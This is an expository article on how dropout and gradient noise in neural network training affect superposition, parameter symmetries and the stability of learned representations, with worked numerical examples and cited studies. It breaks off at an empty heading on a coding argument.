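# Dropout and gradient noise in neural network training, and the stability of learned representations

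## What is perturbed in training, and three meanings of stability

Dropout and gradient noise are two sources of randomness in the training of artificial neural networks. A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between units until the outputs are good. Dropout switches off some units at random during training. Gradient noise arises because each adjustment is based on a small random sample of the training data. Sampling saves computation, and dropout often improves results on new data, but both also affect what the network encodes internally. This matters for interpretability, which tries to work out what a trained network's internal numbers represent, because a description of those numbers is of little use if they would have been different at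 a later time or with different random choices.

### One training step, with numbers

Suppose a network has two inputs, two hidden units and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies the inputs by its weights, adds the results and replaces a negative total with zero. This last operation, called ReLU, is one of several common activation functions. If unit 1 has weights (1, 1) and unit 2 has weights (2, −0.5), then for the input (1, 2), unit 1 gives 3 and unit 2 gives 1. These two numbers are the units' activations, and the vector (3, 1) is the layer's representation of the input. The output unit combines them with weights 1 and 2, so the output is 5.

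Suppose the correct answer is 4, and the loss is half the squared error. The gradient lists how fast the loss rises as each weight rises. The gradient for an output weight is the error times the activation it multiplies, which gives 3 and 1 here. The gradient for a hidden unit's incoming weights is the error times the unit's output weight times the inputs, which gives (1, 2) and (2, 4). Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights. With a multiple of 0.01, the output weights fall to 0.97 and 1.99, the hidden weights also change, and the output for the same input drops from 5 to about 4.65. Training repeats this step a very large number of times.

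At every step, dropout sets each hidden activation to zero with probability *p*, the dropout rate. If it zeroes unit 2 and the surviving unit keeps its value, the representation becomes (3, 0), the output becomes 3, and the error becomes −1 instead of +1. The gradient for the first output weight flips from 3 to −3, so the step raises that weight instead of lowering it, and unit 2's weights do not change. The noise enters in the forward pass (the calculation from input to output) and reaches the weights through the gradient.

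Batch sampling adds noise to the weight update but not to the forward pass. For example, a second training example has input (1, 0) and correct answer 6. Its activations are (1, 2), its output is 5, and its gradient for the first output weight is −1. Averaged over both examples, the gradient for that weight is 1. A step that draws only the first example uses a gradient of 3, and one that draws only the second uses −1. Gradient noise is the difference between the gradient on the batch and the gradient over all the data, so here it is +2 or −2. In either case, the activations depend only on the current weights and the input. The noise affects later activations by changing the weights.

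Neither kind of noise normally continues after training. Practitioners switch dropout off before using the model, and the weights no longer change. The same input then produces the same activations every time, apart from small rounding differences in the hardware. (A chatbot's answers do vary, because the software draws each word at random from probabilities the network has computed, but the activations for a given text so far are the same.) Training noise therefore affects a finished model's representations only because it helped determine the final weights.

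### Stable against what?

"Stable" has at least three meanings in this literature, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

A representation is stable under perturbation of the finished model if it, or the behaviour that depends on it, survives a deliberate disturbance. Typical disturbances are adding noise to the activations and ablation, which is removing or overwriting a component's activation to see what the network loses. Ablation can be misleading as a test of what a unit does, because if several units encode the same feature (redundancy), removing one may change almost nothing even though the network was using it.

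Stability over further training is whether a model's representations persist when its weights are updated again, for instance because a company fine-tunes it. Someone interpreting the model needs tools built before the update to work after it. A detector for some internal signal at one checkpoint can fail at the next if the representation has shifted. Representations can shift without any change in performance, which is known as representational drift.

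Stability across runs is the degree to which networks that differ only in their seed learn similar representations. The seed determines the initial weights, the order of the data and the dropout masks. Researchers need this kind of stability to generalize a finding about what one network learned to other networks trained on the same task.

The two-unit network shows that a representation can be stable in one sense but not another. Suppose a second run, with another seed, ends with the same weights except that the two hidden units have changed places. In both networks, adding 0.1 to either hidden activation moves the output by at most 0.2, so both are equally stable under that small perturbation. But on the input (1, 2), the activation of unit 1 is 3 in one run and 1 in the other, so a claim about "unit 1" does not hold across runs. Conversely, if some feature had exactly one dedicated unit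 in every run, the feature would reproduce perfectly, but ablating that unit would remove it.

### Features, and how a layer can hold too many of them

A feature is a property of the input that the network encodes, often as a direction in the layer's activation space. If a dog in a picture moves the representation by roughly (0.6, 0.8), whatever else is in the picture, then "contains a dog" is a feature with that direction. Definitions vary between papers. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) leans towards calling something a feature if a sufficiently large network would reliably have a neuron dedicated to it, and concedes that this is slightly circular. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also requires a causal test, in which changing the feature's activation should change the behaviour tied to the concept.

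Elhage and colleagues tested whether a layer can hold more features than it has dimensions. Their toy model takes a list of *n* feature values, each of them zero with probability *S* (the sparsity) and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1. It compresses the list into a shorter vector $h = Wx$ and reconstructs it as $x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$, with a loss that weights errors by each feature's importance. With five features and two dimensions, the model trained on dense data gave the two most important features a dimension each and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four features as two antipodal pairs, with the features in each pair in opposite directions on the same line. At 90% it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. Storing more features than dimensions in this way is called superposition, and a version of the model without the final ReLU never did it.

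A single antipodal pair shows why. Suppose two features are stored in one number, $h = x_1 - x_2$, and read back as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$. If only the first is present, at 0.8, the read-out is (0.8, 0), which is exact. Without the ReLU it would be (0.8, −0.8), and there would be an error whenever either feature was present. With the ReLU, errors occur only when both are present: values of 0.8 and 0.5 come back as 0.3 and 0. At 80% sparsity, both are present 4% of the time. For two equally important features, the expected squared error is then about 0.013, against 0.057 for storing only one feature and guessing the other's average. If both features are always present, sharing is worse, with an expected squared error of 0.33 against 0.083.

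Superposition produces polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features and are therefore hard to interpret. If the first corner of the pentagon lies on the axis of unit 1, that unit has the value 1 when feature 1 is fully present on its own, 0.31 for feature 2 or 5, and −0.81 for feature 3 or 4.

How far this applies to real networks is less settled than the idea's popularity suggests. Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear" what would generalise. Four years later, Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons are very common in such models, but they can also form when there are enough neurons to represent each feature separately, so finding them doesn't establish that superposition is the cause.

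A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, trained on the first one's activations to try to undo superposition. It computes a long list of non-negative entries $z = \sigma(W_{enc}h + b_{enc})$, most of them zero, and reconstructs the activations as $\hat{h} = W_{dec}z + b_{dec}$. In the pentagon case, the activations (0.25, 0.76) look like two partly active units. An SAE with the five corner directions in its dictionary could represent them as 0.8 of feature 2 alone.

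### Changing the weights and keeping the output

The toy model does not fix the angle of the pentagon. Rotating every stored direction by the same amount replaces $W$ with $RW$, but the output stays the same because it depends on $(RW)^\top RW = W^\top W$. A change of weights that leaves the output unchanged is called a parameter symmetry. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) gives the general rule for a hidden layer with no activation function, which is that multiplying the incoming weights by any invertible matrix and the outgoing weights by its inverse has no effect on the output. This allows stretching and shearing as well as rotation.

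An activation function removes most of this freedom. Suppose two hidden units have totals of (3, −1), which the ReLU turns into (3, 0). If the totals are first rotated by 90 degrees, they become (1, 3), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, so rotating back gives (3, −1) instead of (3, 0). Because the result now depends on the individual axes, the layer has a privileged basis. This encourages features to line up with single neurons but does not guarantee that they will. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, the units of the MLP blocks have a privileged basis, but on the standard account the residual stream, the running vector to which each block adds its result, does not.

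Swapping two units in a layer, along with their weights, doesn't change the network's output, whatever the activation function, as long as all units share it. A layer of *d* units has *d*! orderings (*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, 2026), which is 3,628,800 for ten units. With ReLU, rescaling a unit's weights, for example by doubling the incoming weights and halving the outgoing ones, also leaves the output unchanged. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) proves that for some weight settings, which fill a region of non-zero volume, swapping and rescaling are the only such symmetries.

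Networks with spare units are more stable under perturbation. If we split unit 1 of the worked example into two identical copies, each with an output weight of 0.5 instead of 1, the output for the input (1, 2) is still 5. But ablating unit 1 in the original network cuts the output to 2, while ablating one copy cuts it only to 3.5. The two networks compute the same function on every input but differ in their stability under perturbation.

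### Neuron, direction, subspace, distances

Whether a representation "stays the same" therefore also depends on what one compares. Four levels recur in the literature:

| Level | What has to match | A change that breaks the match but not the output |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | The same unit responds to the same inputs | Swapping two units |
| Direction | The same vector encodes the feature | Rotating a layer that has no activation function |
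| Subspace | The same set of directions jointly holds a group of features | Rotating such a layer so that a plane tilts into a further dimension |
| Distances | Pairs of inputs lie as far apart as before | Rescaling a ReLU unit |

A failure of stability at the neuron level can be trivial. If two runs differ only by a swap of units, matching the units removes the difference. Changes in feature directions are harder to repair, but the subspace containing the features can stay the same. For example, if two features in the plane of units 1 and 2 of a three-unit layer rotate within that plane, each feature's direction changes, but unit 3 still carries neither of them.

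Something like this occurs in SAEs. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same activations of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, changing only the SAE's seed. They counted a dictionary feature as recurring in another SAE if that SAE had a feature with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. On average, a feature recurred in about 75% of the other SAEs, but many features recurred nearly every time and a smaller group almost never did. The features in that smaller group still spanned much the same subspace in each SAE, and masking them did little damage to the language model's predictions. Barez and colleagues give a lower figure for SAEs generally, often under 50% of features in common between seeds, so 75% is not necessarily typical. None of this is evidence about separately trained language models, since the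 language model was the same throughout.

Distances between representations are attractive for comparing separate networks because swaps and rotations do not affect them. However, rescaling does change these distances. In the worked example, the representations (3, 1) and (1, 2) have a squared distance of 5. Doubling unit 2's activations and halving its output weight to compensate raises the squared distance to 8. A spare unit can change it even more. Adding a third unit to the original network, with incoming weights (0, 10) and an output weight of zero, leaves the output unchanged but raises the squared distance from 5 to 405.

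Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, trained ReLU networks on XOR, the task of reporting whether exactly one of two inputs is on. They compared the networks by the table of similarities between the representations of every pair of inputs. After they added, duplicated and rescaled units, networks that computed exactly the same function could have nearly uncorrelated tables, and networks that computed different functions could have highly correlated ones. Similar tables alone are therefore weak evidence that two networks compute the same function. However, they also proved that, under certain conditions, picking the weights with the smallest overall size restores a unique geometry.

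The four levels also cannot be put in a single order from weaker to stronger agreement. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, analysed a linear autoencoder, a network without activation functions that compresses its input and reconstructs it. In their idealised version of noiseless training, two runs on the same data agree on everything that a linear readout can extract from the representation, but almost surely disagree on distances. More data does not help, because the initial weights determine how the representation is stretched, but weight decay, which pulls all weights slightly towards zero, does help. Networks that disagree on distances can still agree on their order. If one network places three inputs at distances 1, 2 and 4 from a fourth, and another places them at 1, 4 and 16, both rank the three inputs the same way from nearest to farthest. Shi and colleagues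 confirmed their main predictions in models that met their assumptions, but several predictions failed in trained networks that did not meet them.

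## How dropout works and what it penalises

During training, dropout randomly sets some of a layer's activations to zero before passing them on. It draws a random mask value for each unit, which is 0 with probability *p* and 1 otherwise, and multiplies the unit's activation by it. It then divides the remaining activations by 1 − *p*, so at *p* = 0.5 they double. The rest of the forward pass, the loss and the gradients are computed as usual from the altered activations. Every example gets a new mask at every step.

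In the two-unit network from the first section, the activations were (3, 1), the output weights (1, 2) and the correct answer 4. At *p* = 0.5 there are four equally likely masks:

| Units kept | Activations passed on | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | (6, 2) | 10 | 18 |
| Unit 1 only | (6, 0) | 6 | 2 |
| Unit 2 only | (0, 2) | 4 | 0 |
| Neither | (0, 0) | 0 | 8 |

Suppose the draw keeps only unit 1. The error is +2, so the gradient for the first output weight is 2 × 6 = 12. The gradient for unit 1's incoming weights also includes the factor of 2 from the rescaling, so it is (4, 8). The gradients for unit 2's incoming and outgoing weights are zero because its activation didn't reach the output. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, call the surviving units a "thinned" network. Each example in a batch trains its own thinned network, and the update averages their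 gradients.

With rescaling, the four outputs average 5, which is what the network gives without dropout. If the surviving units kept their original values, the average would be 2.5, and the full network would produce twice its average output during training. Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) introduced dropout in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*. They did not rescale the activations during training, and instead halved the outgoing weights afterwards.

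Practitioners remove the mask at inference because it would only do harm there. With the mask on, the same input would give 0, 4, 6 or 10 at random, with an average loss of 7. The full network gives 5 every time, with a loss of 0.5. (Some methods keep the mask on deliberately, for instance to estimate how uncertain a model is.)

### The penalty for a linear output

The gap between 7 and 0.5 is the penalty that dropout adds to the training objective. For a linear output and squared error it has an exact formula. Write the output as $y = \sum_i r_i w_i a_i$, where $a_i$ is a unit's activation, $w_i$ its output weight, and $r_i$ is 0 with probability *p* and $1/(1-p)$ otherwise. Then $\mathbb{E}[r_i] = 1$, so the mean output is unchanged. Also $\mathbb{E}[r_i^2] = 1/(1-p)$, so each $r_i$ has variance $1/(1-p) - 1 = p/(1-p)$. The draws are independent, so the variances add:

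$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i (w_i a_i)^2$$

If the correct answer is $t$ and the mean output is $\bar y$, the expected squared error is $(\bar y - t)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(y)$. In the example, the variance is 9 + 4 = 13. The loss was half the squared error, so the variance adds 6.5 to it, which accounts for the whole gap. The factor $p/(1-p)$ rises steeply with the dropout rate, from about 0.11 at $p = 0.1$ to 1 at $p = 0.5$ and 4 at $p = 0.8$.

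At *p* = 0.5, a single unit with activation 1 and output weight 1 outputs either 0 or 2, with variance 1. If four identical units replace it, each with activation 1 and weight 0.25, the output without dropout is still 1, but the variance falls to 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. With *n* copies, each with weight 1/*n*, the variance is 1/*n*. Dropout therefore favours spreading a signal over duplicate units, even though the duplicates add nothing to what the network can compute.

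Weight decay does not have this effect in a ReLU network if it applies equally to incoming and outgoing weights. A unit can be split into *n* copies with all its incoming and outgoing weights divided by √*n*. Each copy then contributes 1/*n* of the original amount, so the output and the sum of squared weights stay the same, but the dropout penalty falls by a factor of *n*. Rescaling a ReLU unit leaves every product $w_i a_i$ unchanged, so the dropout penalty does not favour any particular scale, whereas weight decay does.

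### Co-adaptation, and whether copies are a good solution

Hinton and colleagues explained dropout differently, as a way to prevent co-adaptation, where a unit is useful only in combination with several specific other units. Such combinations can fit the training data very well but fail on new data. Because dropout can remove any of the other units during training, each unit has to be useful in many different contexts.

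The variance formula quantifies this. Suppose two units produce an output of 1 by contributing +3 and −2, with the second correcting the excess of the first. At *p* = 0.5 the variance is 9 + 4 = 13, compared with 1 for a single unit contributing 1 and 0.5 for two units contributing 0.5 each. Both the formula and the original account therefore imply that dropout penalises large contributions that cancel.

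Srivastava and colleagues seem to disagree with the derivation about whether dropout favours copies. They call copying each hidden unit many times a poor solution, for the same reason that repeating every symbol is a poor way to send a message through a noisy channel, and they expect the units in a layer to keep learning different things. Whether copying is best depends largely on how many units there are to spare. For one output and a fixed number of units, the sum of squares is smallest when all units contribute equally on every input, which makes them copies up to scale. A real layer has to serve many outputs with a limited number of units, and each additional copy uses up a unit that could have carried something else. Partial overlap, with each unit helping several features, may then do better than exact duplication. The derivation therefore supports a pressure towards redundancy, of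 which copying is the simplest case.

The early experiments showed that dropout improved results, but gave weaker evidence of why. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the best published standard network made 160 test errors. Hinton and colleagues got about 130 by dropping half the hidden units and limiting the length of each unit's incoming weight vector, and about 110 by also dropping 20% of the pixels. To look for co-adaptation, Srivastava and colleagues trained two autoencoders with 256 hidden units on the digits, one with dropout and one without. The reconstruction errors were similar, but individual units seemed to detect strokes, edges and spots with dropout, while most seemed to detect nothing meaningful without it. They concluded that dropout breaks up co-adaptations, and that this is "probably" the main reason for the better generalisation. This conclusion rests on a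 visual judgement about one pair of networks, which does not separate the effect of reducing co-adaptation from dropout's other effects.

The 2012 paper also explained dropout as a way of training a very large number of networks at once and averaging them. A layer of *n* units has 2ⁿ thinned networks, or 1,024 for ten units, and they all share weights. The full network is used in place of their average. With one hidden layer and a softmax output (which turns the network's final totals into probabilities), the full network computes exactly the normalised geometric mean of all the thinned networks' predictions. With more layers it is an approximation, but apparently a good one. When Srivastava and colleagues averaged the predictions of randomly sampled thinned networks on MNIST, they needed about 50 samples per image to match the full network, and further samples improved on it only slightly.

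### A penalty that depends on the data

Ordinary L2 regularisation penalises each weight by its square, regardless of the data. In the formula above, the penalty on a weight is its square times the squared activation it multiplies, so it depends on how often and how strongly that activation occurs. *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (Wager, Wang and Liang, 2013) derives this penalty for models without hidden layers, where dropout acts on the inputs. For linear regression the result is exact, and summing over the training examples gives an L2 penalty in which each squared weight is multiplied by the sum of its squared inputs.

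For logistic regression, which predicts the probability $\pi_i$ that example *i* belongs to a class, they derived an approximation:

$$R \approx \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i \pi_i(1-\pi_i)\sum_j x_{ij}^2\,\beta_j^2$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is input *j* of example *i*, and $\beta_j$ is that input's weight. An example in which the input is zero adds nothing to the penalty on that weight. If one word occurs in 4 of 100 documents and another occurs in all of them, the penalty for the rare word is a twenty-fifth as large, given equal weights and equally confident predictions. The penalty also shrinks as predictions become more confident, since $\pi(1-\pi)$ is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 and about 0.05 at 0.95. The penalty is therefore small for features that are rare but decisive when they occur.

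Wager and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 75 training examples, 50 useful features that were each active 4% of the time, and 1,000 useless features that were always active. On test examples where a useful feature was active, dropout reached 73% accuracy and tuned L2 regularisation reached 66%. Over all test examples, most of which contained little or no signal, dropout reached 55% and L2 reached 53%.

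Wager and colleagues' analysis also complicates the account of co-adaptation, because in logistic regression dropout can favour features that reinforce one another while still penalising those that cancel. Confidence depends on all the active features together, so a rare feature is penalised less only if the others help to make the prediction confident whenever it appears. They describe the favoured features as "positively co-adapted".

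### Where the formula stops being exact

With several linear outputs, $w_i^2$ becomes the squared length of a unit's vector of outgoing weights. *Analyzing noise in autoencoders and deep networks* (Poole, Sohl-Dickstein and Ganguli, 2014) showed that the penalty remains exact for an autoencoder with a non-linear encoder if the noise acts on the hidden activations, the decoder is linear and the loss is squared error. If the noise enters before a non-linearity, the paper's formulas hold only when the noise is small.

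With a second ReLU layer, dropout can change even the mean output. Suppose a unit in that layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a_1 - a_2)$ and both activations are 1. Without dropout, the output is 0. At *p* = 0.5, the four masks give values of 0, 2, −2 and 0 for $a_1 - a_2$. The ReLU turns these into 0, 2, 0 and 0, so the average output is 0.5.

For deep networks, Wei, Kakade and Ma (2020), in *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout*, used a Taylor expansion, which approximates the loss near the undisturbed activations by its slope and curvature. The slope term averages to zero because the noise has mean zero. What remains, for dropout on one layer with activations $h_j$, is

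$$R \approx \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j h_j^2\,\frac{\partial^2 \ell}{\partial h_j^2}$$

For a linear output and half the squared error, the second derivative is $w_j^2$, and the formula reduces to the earlier one. In general, the second derivative measures how sharply the loss $\ell$ bends when that activation changes, which depends on every later layer. The formula is approximate because it assumes small disturbances, but at high dropout rates, the disturbance from setting an activation to zero or doubling it is not small. It is also approximate because Wei and colleagues left out the curvature that comes from the network's own non-linearity and kept only the part that comes from the loss.

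The approximation still works rather well. For next-word prediction, the remaining term gives the most weight to words to which the model assigns intermediate probability. When Wei and colleagues weighted all words equally instead, the regulariser was hardly better than L2.

The formula gives the penalty for a fixed set of activations, but training also changes the activations. *Asymptotics of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Dropout Regularization in Linear Models* (2024) summarises theory on networks with one hidden layer, where averaging over the mask leads to a nuclear-norm penalty. The nuclear norm of a matrix is the sum of its singular values, the factors by which it stretches its principal directions. Penalising it favours maps that use few independent directions, though each direction can still be spread over many units, as in the example with four copies. There is no comparable exact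 result for deep non-linear networks, so the claim that dropout favours duplicates in them is a prediction that has to be tested by experiment.

### A changed objective and a noisier update

Each training step uses only one random mask, which adds noise to the gradient. In the two-unit example, the gradient for the first output weight is 36, 12, 0 or 0, depending on the mask. The average is 12, compared with 3 without dropout. The additional 9 is the slope of the penalty, and would remain even if every step averaged over all the masks. The noise is the variation around 12, which comes from drawing one mask per step.

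Wei and colleagues separated dropout's effect on the objective from the noise it adds to the gradient by averaging each example's loss over *k* dropout masks before computing the gradient. The objective stays the same for any *k*, while the variance that the masks add to the gradient falls by a factor of *k*. They kept the batch size fixed, so changing *k* did not change the noise from batch sampling. They trained LSTMs, a type of recurrent language model, on two small text collections, Penn Treebank and WikiText-2, with a dropout rate of 0.4. Performance on held-out text got steadily worse as *k* rose. To check that the missing noise was responsible, they added artificial noise of matching size and structure to the runs with *k* = 4, which restored performance to the level of ordinary dropout.

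Their results on Penn Treebank show how much each part contributes. The measure is perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better:

| Training method | Best validation perplexity |
|---|---|
| Tuned L2 regularisation | 112.04 |
| Approximate dropout penalty, no added noise | 84.52 |
| Ordinary dropout | 73.76 |
| Approximate penalty plus matching gradient noise | 72.99 |

Most of the improvement over L2 came from the changed objective, but the noise accounted for about another 11 points. The noise did not give the same benefit with more data. On WikiText-103, which is about fifty times the size of WikiText-2, a transformer reached a perplexity of 23.39 with one mask per step and 23.14 with four, against 29.45 with no regularisation. On a fifth of that dataset, four masks did slightly worse than one (47.40 against 46.05). The noisy update seems to help mainly when data are scarce.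 The pressure towards redundancy derived above comes from the changed objective and does not depend on this noise.

### Dropping groups, heads and layers

How much duplicates reduce the variance depends on how independent their dropout draws are. If all four copies in the earlier example share one draw, they are either all dropped or all doubled, so the output is again 0 or 2 and the variance returns to 1. If the copies are split into two pairs, with one independent draw per pair, the variance is 0.5.

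*Adaptive structured noise injection for shallow and deep neural networks* (Khalfaoui, Boyd and Vert, 2019) gives the general penalty for a linear model with squared error and centred inputs. If the inputs are multiplied by noise with mean 1 and covariance $\lambda\Sigma$, the penalty is $\lambda\, w^\top (C \odot \Sigma)\, w$, where *C* is the covariance of the inputs and ⊙ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. Independent noise keeps only the diagonal of *C*, so the penalty is a sum of squared weights, each multiplied by the variance of its input. Noise shared by all inputs keeps the whole of *C*, so the penalty is proportional to the variance of the model's output, regardless of how much each input contributes to it.

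Rotating the layer changes the penalty for independent noise but not for shared noise. At *p* = 0.5, a contribution of 1 from a single unit has a variance of 1. If a 45-degree rotation splits that contribution equally between two units, the total variance is 0.5. Independent dropout therefore creates a privileged basis even in a layer with no activation function.

Several variants use correlated masks. SpatialDropout, for image networks, drops a whole feature map (all the outputs of one filter across the image) because neighbouring positions carry much the same information. Another method identifies groups of correlated features and drops each group as a block. Khalfaoui and colleagues gave the noise the same covariance as the units themselves, so near-copies receive nearly the same noise and copying a unit no longer helps average it out. They report better accuracy and less redundancy in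 simple networks.

Transformers can also be trained by dropping entire attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, or entire layers. Stochastic depth and LayerDrop both drop layers. The residual stream bypasses the missing layer, so the network still produces an output. By the same arithmetic, copying a feature protects it against the loss of a head only if the copy is in a different head. This reasoning is exact only where the later computation is linear, but it suggests that the size of the dropped component determines where redundancy should form.

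Other variants change the noise instead of the grouping. DropConnect zeroes individual weights. Gaussian dropout multiplies each activation by a random number with mean 1 and variance $p/(1-p)$, which for a linear output and squared error gives exactly the same penalty as zeroing units. Srivastava and colleagues measured 0.95% error with Gaussian dropout and 1.08% with standard dropout on MNIST, and 12.5% and 12.6% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs.

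### Where dropout is still in use

Early dropout rates were high, typically 0.2 to 0.5 for hidden units according to Srivastava and colleagues. Transformer language models mostly used lower rates. The original transformer of 2017 used 0.1 in its base version and 0.3 in its large one, and BERT, a widely used Google language model from 2018, used 0.1. In the linear formula, a rate of 0.1 gives a ninth of the penalty at 0.5, so findings from networks trained with high dropout may overstate dropout's effect on these models.

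*Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025) describes a recent trend away from dropout in pretraining very large models, and found that smaller models also did better without it when they saw each text only once. Srivastava and colleagues had already found that the benefit on MNIST grew and then shrank as they added data, and they attributed their small gain on a large collection of news articles to the lack of serious overfitting there. Dropout also slows training, by a factor of two to three in their experiments. The move away from dropout matters for interpretability because redundancy in a model pretrained without it needs some other explanation.

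Fine-tuning is different because it often passes over a small dataset several times. Google, for example, pretrained its 2022 language model PaLM without dropout but used a dropout rate of 0.1 in most fine-tuning. When Hinton and colleagues introduced dropout, they used it to fine-tune a pretrained digit classifier, which cut its errors from 118 to 92. The learning rate has to be low. Srivastava and colleagues found that fine-tuning with dropout at the learning rates used for training from scratch erased what the network had learned in pretraining.

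Overfitting may also return to pretraining as developers run short of new text and repeat what they have. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained a model with 150 million parameters on 75 million tokens (words or pieces of words) for 100 passes. Its loss on held-out text was lowest after 16 passes, at 4.015, and then rose. When 15% of the input tokens were replaced with random ones, the loss was lowest after 28 passes, at 3.841. *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025) found that performance declined in a similar way when further training repeated a small specialist dataset too often. It attributed the decline to an imbalance in how the model learns different tokens, and argued that regularisation should depend on how predictable each token is.

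These methods put the noise into the text, not into the hidden units. A corrupted token disturbs all the units that process it, so the argument for duplicating individual neurons does not directly apply to these methods. The same is true of BPE-dropout, which randomly varies how text is split into tokens, so that a repeated document looks different on each pass. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) tested when to switch BPE-dropout off, using models with 45 million parameters. Switching it off for the last 20% of training improved on leaving it on throughout by an average of only 0.0028 bits per byte of text. Switching it off for the last half was worse by 0.093 bits per byte when the models saw the data 16 times.

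## How dropout changes the way features are shared among neurons

Suppose *n* units carry a feature, and dropout zeroes each unit independently with probability *p*. In a given training step, dropout zeroes at least one of them with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. If each unit carries a full copy of the feature, dropout erases it only by zeroing every copy, which happens with probability $p^n$. At *p* = 0.1, spreading a feature over five units instead of one raises the chance of some disturbance from 10% to 41%, but lowers the chance of complete loss from 10% to one in 100,000.

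The effect of dropping some of a feature's units depends on how the network represents the feature. If the next layer averages five copies of the feature, losing one does little harm. Dropout at a rate of 10% divides the surviving activations by 0.9, so the average is 1.11 times its normal value when all five copies survive and 0.89 times when four do. One of these two cases occurs 92% of the time. A representation in which features share units is more fragile, because the network tells features apart by their pattern across units, and a missing unit can make one pattern look like another.

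This happens in the pentagon from the first section, which stores five features in two units. Feature 2 on its own gives the activations (0.31, 0.95). If dropout zeroes unit 2, the activations become (0.31, 0). Ignoring the rescaling and the bias, the read-out is then 0.31 for feature 1, which is absent, and 0.10 for feature 2, which is present. If the layer instead stores four features as antipodal pairs along the two neuron axes, losing unit 2 erases two features but never makes one look like another. Dropout can therefore both discourage codes that depend on an exact pattern of activations and encourage duplicates.

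### Dropout in the toy model

Elhage and colleagues trained their toy model without dropout. In informal experiments, adding dropout to the hidden layer mostly reduced superposition. One set of experiments used five features of decreasing importance, two hidden units and a dropout rate of 0.4. Even when the features were very sparse, the model stored only antipodal pairs aligned with the neuron axes, never the pentagon. With 20 features and five hidden units, dropout again reduced superposition for sparse features.

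Dropout also made the reconstructions worse, but one comparison suggests that weaker learning was not the only reason these models had less superposition. A model without dropout, trained only until it performed as badly as the dropout model, still had much more superposition. At a dropout rate of 0.15, both performance and superposition were between the two extremes.

For dense features of unequal importance, dropout slightly increased superposition. The model stored some of the less important features weakly, in overlapping directions, instead of ignoring them. This may be because dropout makes every stored feature unreliable, so the model shortens the vectors of the important features and moves part of the reconstruction into the output bias, which dropout does not affect. Extra features would then cause less interference when they overlap with these shorter vectors. This explanation is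 speculative but consistent with the effect disappearing when all features were equally important. Separate experiments also found that dropout generally decreased superposition, except at low dropout rates for some levels of sparsity.

### Why the neuron axes become special

With dropout, some orientations of the pentagon work better than others, whereas without it they all work equally well. In the previous section's example, at *p* = 0.5, a 45-degree rotation changes both the activations and the readout weights from (1, 0) to (0.71, 0.71), which lowers the noise term (the variance that dropout adds to the output) from 1 to 0.5.

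Isotropic Gaussian noise, which is equally strong in every direction, treats the two cases alike. It adds an independent random number with variance $\sigma^2$ to each activation, so the output has variance

$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_i w_i(a_i+\varepsilon_i)\Big) = \sigma^2\sum_i w_i^2.$$

This is $\sigma^2$ for both (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71), because a rotation does not change the length of the weight vector. Dropout differs because its disturbance of each unit is proportional to that unit's own activation. (The same is true of Gaussian dropout, which therefore also singles out the axes. Additive noise can still affect individual neurons once there is an activation function, for instance by making them fire sparsely.)

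Moving a feature off the neuron axes reduces the noise in its own readout, but a layer normally serves more than one readout, and the others can become noisier. Suppose a second feature has direction (0, 1) before the rotation and (0.71, −0.71) after it, and only the first feature is present. The second feature's readout should then be zero, as it always is in the original code. In the rotated code, its two contributions are 0.5 and −0.5, which cancel only if dropout keeps both units or drops both, so this readout has a noise term of 0.5. The noise terms of the two readouts add up to 1 in either code. The total also stays the same for any complete set of perpendicular linear readouts of unit length, because their noise terms add up to $\sum_i a_i^2$, which a rotation leaves unchanged.

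Dropout therefore makes the axes special, but whether features should line up with them depends on which errors matter most, how many features there are and what happens after the readout. In the two-feature example, a ReLU on each output removes the negative half of the false signal, so the total error of the rotated code drops to 0.75 and the rotated code is better. If the layer also stores two features in the opposite directions, the removed half reappears as a false signal for one of them, and the total returns to 1.

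One set of experiments trained many toy models with two hidden units and equally important features, and recorded the direction of the longest feature vector in each. Without dropout, these directions were spread evenly around the circle. With dropout, and with each feature present 20% of the time, there were at least three regimes, including one at low dropout rates where the directions avoided the neuron axes and one above about 50% where they aligned with them. With dense features, the effect was much weaker or absent. In larger models, too, features aligned with the axes only at dropout rates above about 50%. The earlier experiments with unequal importance produced alignment at a dropout rate of 40%, so the threshold depends on the set-up. The calculation above explains why dropout breaks the symmetry, but not why the directions switch from avoiding the axes to aligning with them as the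 rate rises.

Dropout is one of several operations that treat the neuron axes differently from other directions. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) compared how activations align with a random basis, the standard neuron basis and the basis that the activation function privileges, and found clear alignment only with the last. This supports the general principle that axes become special because of the operations applied to them, although the comparison concerned activation functions and not dropout.

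### The coding argument

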